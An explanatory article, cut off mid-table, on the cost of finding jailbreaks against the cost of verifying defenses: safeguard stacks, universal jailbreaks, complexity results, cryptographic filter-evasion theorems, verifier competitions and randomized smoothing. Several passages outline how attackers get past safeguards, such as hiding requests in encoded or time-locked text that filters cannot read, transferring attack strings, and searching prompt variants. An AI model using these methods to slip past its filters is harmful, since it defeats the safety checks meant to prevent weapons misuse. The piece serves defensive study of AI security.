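# The cost of finding jailbreaks compared with the cost of verifying AI defenses

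## What are the costs of attacking and of verifying an AI system's defenses?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for producing a nerve agent. Attackers spend queries, computing time, money or hours of skilled work to find one. Verifying a defense means producing evidence, by proof, statistical certificate or testing, that no attack in a stated set succeeds. This takes the same kinds of resources, and usually far more of them, because an attacker can stop at the first success while the defender has to account for every input in the set.

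Most current work on this problem concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the older theory concerns image classifiers, where the inputs are simpler and the mathematics is easier to write down.

### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Companies protect a deployed model in layers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Input and output filters, usually smaller models that classify text, screen what the user sends and what the model writes back. Internal monitors check the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Companies can also act against customers' accounts. According to OpenAI's *safety checks* guide for developers, an end user can lose access to GPT-5 after a clear violation, and a whole organization can lose access after repeated violations.

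*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one such stack, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scores every exchange. When the score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system decides using a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An attacker needs an input that gets past the model's refusal training and every classifier that reads it.

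A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker pays to find it once and can then reuse it. The required share of requests differs between studies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the research organization FAR.AI, set it at 75% of the requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues required a universal jailbreak to answer all eight of their target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which answered more than five of the eight. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak, so whether the system counts as broken depends on the threshold used.

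The attack success rate is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the share of harmful requests on which an attack works, or the share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance of a break in one attempt. For chemical weapons requests in November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 1.4% rate would have an even chance of at least one break within about 50 attempts. Attempts are probably not independent, since some requests and some attacks are much harder than others, but a determined attacker can clearly have a high chance of success even when the rate per attempt is low.

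### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can know, change and spend. Threat models differ most in how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can calculate how each change to the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the replies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that someone running an open-weight model can also cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any filters, and that the developer can no longer patch it.

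Attackers can also use white-box attacks developed on open models against closed ones. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tuned attack strings on an open model with half a billion parameters and tried them on a different model with 8 billion, which stood in for a closed target. The strings worked on 15% of the test requests. The success rate rose quickly with more computation on the smaller model, then levelled off.

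A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. Developers often train a model on attacks found against it, which is called adversarial training, and a defense that has learned the known attacks tends to look strong against a static list. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, so they describe their standard as a minimum.

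### "Some" against "every"

Let S be the set of inputs that the threat model allows, and let B(x) mean that input x breaks the system. An attack establishes

∃x ∈ S : B(x)

which reads "there is some x in S that breaks the system". Verification has to establish the opposite:

∀x ∈ S : ¬B(x)

or "every x in S fails to break it". The evidence for the attack is a single input, which anyone can rerun. No single input can play that role for the defender. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, use this pair of statements for image classifiers, with S as all the pictures within a small distance of a given picture, and complexity theory gives the difference between them a precise form. They also point to advantages that the symbols leave out. The attacker can learn about the target by querying it, and can work on one input at a time, while the defender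 has to hold a large part of the input space at once.

The formula simplifies the defender's task by assuming that somebody has already specified S. For a chatbot, S might be every text a person could type. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes the threats that defenders of language models must anticipate as broad and still evolving, so a claim about last year's S may have little bearing on this year's.

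B(x) is also hard to evaluate, because deciding whether a reply gives real help with a weapon takes judgment, unlike checking whether a picture of a cat still gets the label "cat". Timm and colleagues used automated graders and compared them with human labels on 600 responses. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, so a test that reports no successful attacks may have missed some.

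### Three kinds of verification

An exact proof is a mathematical argument that covers every x in S. It does not cover anything outside S, or any harm that the formal definition of B fails to capture. For example, a proof that no change of up to 20 characters gets past a filter would not cover a change of 21.

A certificate guarantees, either exactly or with a stated confidence, that no change within a stated set alters the protected result. The usual way to get the statistical kind is randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of an input. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the original input can overturn it. Sampling only estimates the vote, so a small chance of error remains, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

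The third kind of evidence is a failed attack search, where capable people or programs try to break the system and fail. Such a search does not rule out attacks they did not try. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a bounty program sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the Anthropic system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the program then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

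Failed searches for attacks still provide some evidence that a defense works. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks together on small image networks, where they could also compute the exact distance to the nearest successful attack, and the pooled attacks overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5% on average. But this comparison requires computing the exact distance, and anyone who can do that hardly needs the attacks. For larger systems, the evidence usually goes into a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

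### Units of cost

Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for rating language models the same way, and their results show why counting queries is not enough. They measured effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2NL operations, so an 8-billion-parameter model processing 300 tokens needs about 4.8 trillion operations.

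They then tested the final version of Tulu 3, an open model of that size, with three attacks, each allowed ten steps per request. Ready-made templates reached a 50% success rate after an average of 26 trillion operations per request. An attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt needed 72 trillion. A white-box attack that calculates promising changes and tries 128 candidates at every step needed 504 trillion, about twenty times as many as the templates, a difference that counting steps would have mostly hidden.

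Someone who runs the model can convert operations into dollars using the price of hardware. An attacker on a closed model instead pays the company's price per token, and an outsider who does not know N cannot convert that price into operations. Dollar costs also depend on what the attacker already has. Timm and colleagues, whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold between models, assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software.

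Expert time is the hardest to convert into a common unit. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes of expert work to break the biological safeguards of one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. It expects that a novice would take far longer, so the hours required depend on the tester's skill. Skill also doesn't replace queries at a steady rate. When Timm and colleagues combined attack techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 of 500 were for Gemini. The tester's success rate was about 12 times the random rate against Grok and 26 times the random rate against Gemini.

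How often a cost recurs also matters. *SoK* sorts defenses by whether their cost falls in training, in a single extra pass over each input, or in repeated passes. Training is a one-off cost, and so is a testing campaign, such as the estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts spent testing the final system of Cunningham and colleagues. Filters run on every query, including harmless ones, so their cost grows with the number of customers, regardless of the number of attackers. An early version of the Anthropic classifiers added 23% to the computation; the final system has 3.5% of the overhead of the generation before it. Randomized smoothing is also expensive on every query, because it runs many copies of each input.

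Verification is a one-off task only if the system stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive designs and ran a separate campaign on each, using about 1.7 million queries in total. A change to the system can also break an attacker's jailbreak, but the attacker has to replace only that one input.

### A prompt with 50 switches

Suppose an attacker has a prompt with 50 independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain sentence or swap a certain word for a synonym. That makes 2^50 variants, about 1.1 × 10^15. If one variant in a thousand gets past the safeguards, an attacker who tries variants at random will need about 1,000 tries on average to find one that does.

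Now the developer repairs the system and wants to show that the repair worked. If a share p of the variants still worked, the chance that n random tries would all fail is (1 − p)^n, and this drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 3,000 failures in a row support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one variant in a thousand works. Showing that none works, with no knowledge of how the system behaves inside, takes all 10^15 checks. At an imaginary price of one cent per check, the costs are these:

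| Claim | Checks needed | Cost | Working variants that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some variant works (before the repair) | about 1,000 on average | $10 | – |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 work (95% confidence) | about 3,000 | $30 | up to 1.1 trillion |
| Fewer than 1 in a million work (95% confidence) | about 3 million | $30,000 | up to 1.1 billion |
| No variant works | 1.1 × 10^15 | $11 trillion | none |

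Statistical testing therefore takes relatively few queries, as long as the claim is that few variants work and not that none do. Random search takes about 1/p tries to find a working variant, while exhaustive checking takes |S| tries, one for each variant. Exhaustive checking therefore takes about p|S| times as many tries, which is the number of variants that work. If only one variant worked, a random search would on average go through half the set before finding it, and the attacker would be almost as badly off as the verifier. Real attackers rarely search at random, though. If flipping a helpful switch makes the refusal even slightly less firm, the attacker can test the switches one at a time and finish a first pass in about 50 queries.

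Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques into more than 10^8 valid variants, too many to run, so they tested a random sample. Against Grok 4.5, about one variant in 16 was a universal jailbreak. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the 1,000 sampled variants was, which by the 3/n rule puts the share below roughly 0.3%. With 10^8 variants, there could still be up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

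A verifier can sometimes avoid checking inputs one by one. If a filter rewrites the prompt into a standard form that removes the effect of all 50 switches, every variant becomes the same text and one check is enough. If each switch adds a fixed amount to a filter's danger score, independently of the others, the verifier can choose the setting of each switch that lowers the score most, and 50 comparisons give the attacker's best case exactly. Where switches interact, as they generally do in a language model, the verifier can try to calculate a bound that holds for a whole group of variants. If the bound is safe, the entire group is cleared; if not, the verifier splits the group in half by the setting of one switch and tries again on each half. This may finish quickly if the bounds are tight, but looser bounds push the number of checks back towards 10^15. For some simple kinds of classifier,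 there is a fast method that always produces either a proof of safety or a working attack, and Marro and Lombardi cite one for classifiers built on quadratic polynomials. All of these shortcuts rely on structure in the system or in S, and an attacker who can type anything has many more than 50 switches.

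## Is proving a defense harder than breaking it in theory?

Checking inputs one at a time is the slowest way to verify a network. Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives strong reasons to doubt that any method is fast for every network, even when the verifier can read the weights. The attacker faces a similar limit, because a fast method that always finds an attack when one exists would be just as hard to find. The defender is at a disadvantage mainly because the attacker can use methods that sometimes fail, and because robust networks are difficult to build.

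### NP, coNP and the second level

Consider the logical formula

a AND (b OR NOT c)

in which each letter stands for true or false. Does any setting of the letters make the whole formula true? Setting a and b to true does. A formula with n letters has 2^n possible settings, and no known method is fast on all formulas. But anyone can check a proposed setting quickly, by filling in the values.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. coNP is the class in which every no answer has such a proof. An example is deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables is false under every setting of those variables. One setting that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no.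 A proof that the answer is yes has to account for all 2^n settings, and most complexity theorists doubt that a short one always exists.

The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true is NP-complete, even when the formula is in a simple standard form (the problem known as 3SAT). The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP in the same sense.

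The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems about whether some choice works against every response. For example, suppose a defender sets a in the formula above, and an opponent who has seen that choice then sets b and c. The problem is whether some value of a keeps the formula false for every b and c. Setting a to false does. With many letters on each side, though, even checking a proposed choice is a coNP problem. Complexity theorists conjecture that the levels of the hierarchy are distinct. If they are, the hardest problems on the second level have no fast solution, even for a computer that could answer any NP question in a single step.

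### From formulas to neural networks

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so every unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether some input in a region gives a forbidden output. The difficulty is that n units can have up to 2^n patterns.

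Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported earlier, in *Reluplex*, that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Capping the number of ReLU units makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but the running time still rises steeply as the cap increases.

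These are worst-case results, and Katz and colleagues did much better on real networks. They proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has about 2 × 10^90 possible on-off patterns, but their algorithm could ignore many of the units during the search.

Marro and Lombardi extended the hardness result to adversarial attacks, where the attacker may change an input only by a limited distance and wants the network to give a different answer. Their proof turns a formula into a network with one input for each letter, and every input starts at ½. The attacker may move each input by up to ½, to any value between 0 and 1. A value above ½ counts as true and anything else as false. ReLU units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so the network can be built to answer 0 at the starting point and to answer 1 elsewhere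 exactly when the formula is true. For the formula above, the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) means that a and b are true and c is false, so the network answers 1. Any successful attack on this network gives a setting that makes the formula true, so a method that could quickly attack every network could also quickly solve every formula.

Marro and Lombardi prove the result about training by turning some of the letters into weights. Let a be a weight the developer can set to 0 or 1, and let b and c be inputs the attacker controls. Finding a robust network means finding a value of a that keeps the formula false for every choice of b and c. This is the "some, then every" question from the second level.

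| Task | Form of the question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a fixed network at one input | Does some nearby input change the answer? | NP-complete |
| Prove the network robust at that input | Does every nearby input keep the answer? | coNP-complete |
| Find weights that make it robust there | Do some weights keep the answer for every nearby input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The training result depends on restricting which weights the developer can choose. Without that restriction, the developer could choose weights that make the network ignore its input, which would make it perfectly robust but useless. Marro and Lombardi's definition includes a quick test for whether weights are allowed, but it does not require the network to be accurate.

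### Where the defender's disadvantage comes from

The first two rows of the table describe the same computation, so they don't show an advantage for the attacker. An exact attack finds a successful change whenever one exists. If it finishes and finds nothing, the network is robust at that input. A single program can therefore do both jobs in the same worst-case time, and the label "coNP" doesn't mean that verification is slower than exact attack.

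A successful attack is itself a short proof that a defense can be broken, while a proof that a defense is robust may have to be extremely long unless NP and coNP are equal.

The other difference is that the attacker doesn't need an exact method. A search that fails on nine networks out of ten is still a good attack on the tenth, and the attacker will know when it has worked. A verifier who runs the same search and finds nothing hasn't proved that the network is safe. Verifiers can use methods that need less computation than exact ones. These calculate cautious bounds and never wrongly declare a network safe, but they often end without an answer. An attacker who gets no answer can also move on to another input, while a verifier has to resolve the one in question.

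For training, the theory does put the defender's problem in a harder complexity class than the attacker's. Marro and Lombardi offer this as an explanation for why other researchers soon broke so many published defenses. They point out that problems asking whether some choice works against every possible response are much harder in practice than plain 3SAT, and conjecture that the same holds for neural networks.

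That proving a defense is harder than breaking it remains a conjecture for trained networks, because the proof uses networks built to imitate formulas, which training may never produce. Attacking a network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet attacks on real image classifiers usually succeed quickly, so worst-case hardness is evidently a poor guide to typical difficulty. Marro and Lombardi's results extend to any classifier that runs in polynomial time, which would include a chatbot's filters. But they describe how the required computation grows across all possible classifiers, not how much is needed to attack or verify a particular one.

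### Counter-Attack

The extra difficulty of training does not apply to defenses that work while the model is in use. Marro and Lombardi show this with Counter-Attack, which leaves the network unchanged and runs an exact attack on every incoming input. Counter-Attack flags the input if the network classifies any other input within distance ε of it differently, and a person or a slower, more robust model can then take over.

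Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat by less than ε, so that the network labels it "dog". The original picture, which the network still labels "cat", is then within ε of the altered one. When Counter-Attack examines the altered picture, it will therefore always find a nearby input with a different label and flag the picture. An attacker who can make larger changes has to find a picture with the wrong label whose whole neighborhood, out to a distance of ε, has that same label. This is again a "some, then every" problem, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The defender only has to solve an NP-hard problem, so the attacker now has the harder task.

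The defender has to do this for every query, including the harmless ones. Counter-Attack also flags legitimate inputs wherever the network is fragile, so if a network were fragile everywhere, all its inputs would be flagged. Marro and Lombardi expect it to be easy to fool in practice when the attacker can make changes much larger than ε. This last limit is serious for chatbots, because the guarantee requires the altered input to be close to the original, and someone writing a jailbreak doesn't need to stay close to a prompt that the model refuses.

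Exact attacks are also far too slow for large models, so a faster version would have to use quick attacks like the seven that Marro and Lombardi pooled in the test described earlier. They used about 2,300 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). On fast settings, the attacks overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.65% for the digits and 2.04% for the photographs. More thorough settings gave 4.09% and 2.21%, so the extra computation made little difference. The run that included an exact solver to find the true distances took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, while the fast attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer.

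The quick attacks save a great deal of time for a small average error, and the error was regular enough for a simple linear formula to correct most of it. But the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and even with standard training they classified at most 56% of the photographs correctly. The comparison also leaves out the 12% of digits and 16% of photographs for which the solver did not find the exact distance. And since these are averages, the quick attacks could still be far off on particular images, and an attacker would look for those images.

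### Filters with less computation than the model

Filters for language models are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would add cost and delay to every query. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof applies to filters that have no access to the model's internals and that must let ordinary prompts through, so they cannot block everything.

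The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers devised in the 1990s to send messages "to the future". Locking a message is quick, but opening it takes about t steps, which must happen one after another, so extra processors don't help. In the original version, the sender multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. The key to the message is

r^(2^t) mod n

which anyone can reach by squaring r, keeping the remainder on division by n, and repeating this t times. The sender knows p and q and can take a shortcut, by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With the toy values p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings lead to 16. The sender instead works out that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 24 on division by 40, and gets 16 from 2^24 directly. For large primes, the scheme rests on the assumption that nobody without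 p and q can do much better than squaring t times. Quantum algorithms would break this version, but newer puzzles use a different problem that may resist them.

A locked message looks like a string of random digits, which a filter could ban, so Ball and colleagues hide it in ordinary text. A program that writes text uses random numbers to choose each word, and the locked message can replace those numbers. Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the numbers from the text, unlocks the message and answers the request inside. Even a filter designed with full knowledge of the method does not have time to unlock the message, and without unlocking it, the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

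A filter with as much time as the model could open the puzzle and read the request, so the theorem does not apply to it. How much less time a filter must have for the theorem to apply depends on the puzzle. Ball and colleagues describe the usual gap as t steps for the model against t^ε for the filter, where ε is now a number between 0 and 1. If opening the puzzle takes 10^12 steps, the theorem would rule out filters limited to a million steps when ε is 0.5, and filters limited to about 6 × 10^10 steps, a sixteenth of the model's time, when ε is 0.9. It might well not cover a filter that ran for half as long as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that investment in safety must match or exceed investment in capability, but that conclusion goes well beyond a theorem about the running time of one external filter.

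The theorem also does not cover safeguards that read the model's internal activity. Once the model has solved the puzzle, a safeguard of this kind, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's system, might detect the request with little computation.

An output filter can catch harm that a prompt filter misses because it reads the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues note that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize in the answer. In a separate theorem, they proved that when harm is hard to recognize, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail. In that proof, the model hides a locked message in a harmless-looking answer, and opening the message takes exponentially longer than running the model. The proof allows enough time to open it only when measuring harm, which represents what eventually happens in the world. An ordinary user couldn't open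 the message either, so the theorem has little bearing on weapon instructions, which are useless unless somebody can read them. It fits better with Ball and colleagues' example of a complicated business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain clients.

Filters can also rewrite prompts, like the one in the earlier example that removed the effect of all 50 switches. Ball and colleagues proved that this can fail too, if the hidden message survives the edits the filter is allowed to make. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that rewords the prompt enough to destroy the message, but such a filter might also change what an honest user meant.

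These theorems all prove that such models exist, and the models have a special mode for handling hidden messages. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, concedes that this behavior may be contrived, but points out that contrived weaknesses have become real before. It cites a 2016 attack that stole more than $60 million from the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. It also contains theorems in which every polynomial-time prompt filter fails, including filters slower than the model, but there the model actively helps the attacker, using either a secret key they share or the model's own public key.

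Because such models exist, a regulator that had to filter any company's model without seeing its weights could not be sure that any fast filter would work. A company filtering its own model learns much less from the theorem, which does not show that this particular model can open such puzzles or how often the filter will fail. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong. But the weakness that the theorem relies on occurs in practice, at least in a milder form. The article reports that researchers inspired by the proof got requests in a simple code past the filters of several commercial chatbots, which could decode the requests when their filters could not.

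### Can any finite set of guardrails hold?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broader claim that for any policy a developer can write, some adversarial prompts will evade it. When the paper appeared in a journal in 2026, NIST presented it as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

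The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements can't be proved from any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a computer could list. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's version, which is about the length of computer programs. Let x be a prompt that the policy blocks, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for some x. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one such prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a proof that the checker verified, and output the corresponding prompt. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, it is much shorter than n bits, which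 contradicts the statement it found a proof of. So no checker can verify such a proof once n is large enough.

This argument about program lengths is sound, but the conclusion about jailbreaks does not follow from it. The proof chooses x from the prompts that the guardrails already stop, and whether a checker can prove that x has no short program has no bearing on whether they stop it. A chatbot that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. The theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts and the checker cannot settle how long their shortest programs are, but nobody can jailbreak it. A proof along these lines would at least have to require the system to be useful, as Ball and colleagues do by requiring the filter to accept harmless prompts.

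Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a verifier could in principle run the guardrails on every one, but Vassilev writes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits in a modern model's context window. This is a strong argument against exhaustive testing, but it is the counting argument from the 50 switches on a larger scale and does not depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

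None of this shows that robust guardrails exist for a useful chatbot. Vassilev also argues informally that attackers will always find new ways to hide what they want, because language is endlessly ambiguous and any set of rules is finite. The history of jailbreaks makes this plausible, but it isn't a proof either, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many prompts. For example, one rule could block every message over 1,000 characters.

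The practical advice is sounder than the theorem. As NIST describes it, developers should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. Developers can work towards this without proving that attacks are impossible, and Vassilev notes that the theorem doesn't give attackers a method for finding exploits.

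## What does it cost to certify a neural network?

Worst-case theorems don't establish how much computation it takes to certify a particular network. Researchers have measured this mostly on image classifiers. Exact verification and bound propagation both use the network's weights, and current tools combine the two methods. Randomized smoothing doesn't require access to the weights, but it runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each input.

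### Splitting and bounding

An exact verifier can skip many of a ReLU network's on-off patterns because, for a given picture and a given limit on changes, many units stay in the same state whatever the attacker does. It splits into two cases only the undecided units, which some permitted changes switch on and others switch off. It then solves a linear problem for every combination of cases, so k undecided units give up to 2^k branches, or about a million for twenty units.

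Bound propagation avoids the branches by calculating a range for each unit, one layer at a time. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a network has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval method gives y a range from 0 to 2, and the proof fails. But h₁ is positive only when x is positive, and h₂ only when x is negative, so y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The interval method ignores this connection between the two units. In a deep network, this kind of error builds up from layer to layer.

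Splitting the inputs by the sign of x fixes the proof. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. Two undecided units could have given four branches, but only two are needed here because the state of one unit determines the state of the other.

A tighter kind of bound propagation works here without the split. It bounds each unit by a straight line in x, whereas the interval method uses a constant. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2, and these two lines add up to 1. In larger networks, linear bounds usually leave some slack too.

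Branch-and-bound tools therefore combine the two methods. They clear or split whole groups of cases, as in the example with 50 switches. Each split divides the problem by the state of one undecided unit or by the range of one input. The bounds tend to tighten after every split, so the tool can often clear a huge number of branches without visiting them.

### What the tools can verify in 2026

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 programs on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit, and the limits added up to 132 hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties and found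 counterexamples to 1,182 others, which settled 94% of the problems. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
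| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the kind that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. The first attempts on these problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three programs now solve all 186 problems within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs. The competition also included 100 networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, much like those in the hardness proofs. Four programs solved all of them, so worst-case hardness is not yet a practical obstacle at that size.

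The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow the attacker to change only a single pixel, which probably leaves few units undecided. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their benchmark excludes pictures that a simple method could already verify. Another benchmark contains pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function, with one network in each pair rewritten to have more undecided units. The rewritten networks are harder to verify, so difficulty depends partly on how a developer builds the network.

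Counterexamples generally took less computation than proofs. On the CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample in about one second, while most of its proofs took 19 to 25 seconds. The designers had removed the easiest proofs here too, so the difference would be smaller on ordinary pictures. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which runs a standard attack and then tries linear bounds without branching, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. One large benchmark on sentence classification supplied over half of the counterexamples, and without it the figures are 66% and 24%. Simple methods are evidently much closer to the state of the art at finding counterexamples than at finding proofs, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

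Simple attacks can still miss many counterexamples. One benchmark includes counterexamples planted to be hard for standard attacks to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none.

Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The judges can catch a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. A false proof could easily have gone unnoticed there, because the designers had already removed nearly every picture with a known attack. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each program to output a proof that others can check.

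Building a verifier now takes much less expert time. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

### Certifying a majority vote

Branch and bound needs the network's weights, and it slows down as the number of undecided units grows. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems because it certifies only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a leading approach because it scales to large models and can certify robustness to large changes in the input. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version for images in 2019.

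A picture is a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. The verifier makes a noisy copy by adding to each number random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. Every other answer then has a share of at most 1 − p, so "cat" wins the vote if p is above ½.

Suppose an attacker alters the picture by δ, a list of changes with length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares). The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ and keeps its shape. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change.

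The worst case for the defender is a network that answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and "dog" on the other, with the attacker moving straight towards the boundary. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other network with the same p would lose more votes. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For "cat" to have a share of p, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the attacker's move, the distance is shorter by ‖δ‖, and the share of "cat" is

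Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The vote is therefore certain not to change within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then R is about 0.64. A change half that long would still leave "cat" with at least 74% of the vote. The argument covers the worst possible network, so the verifier doesn't need any information about the weights.

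### The number of noisy copies

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from n random copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound turns the count of votes into a lower limit on p that is wrong with at most a chosen probability, α. If k of the n copies vote "cat", the limit is the value of p at which k or more such votes would occur with probability α. When all n copies agree, that probability is simply pⁿ, so the limit is

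p = α^(1/n)

Even a unanimous vote therefore certifies only a limited radius. With α set to 0.001, the limits are as follows:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Largest certified radius | Computation compared with a ten-step attack |
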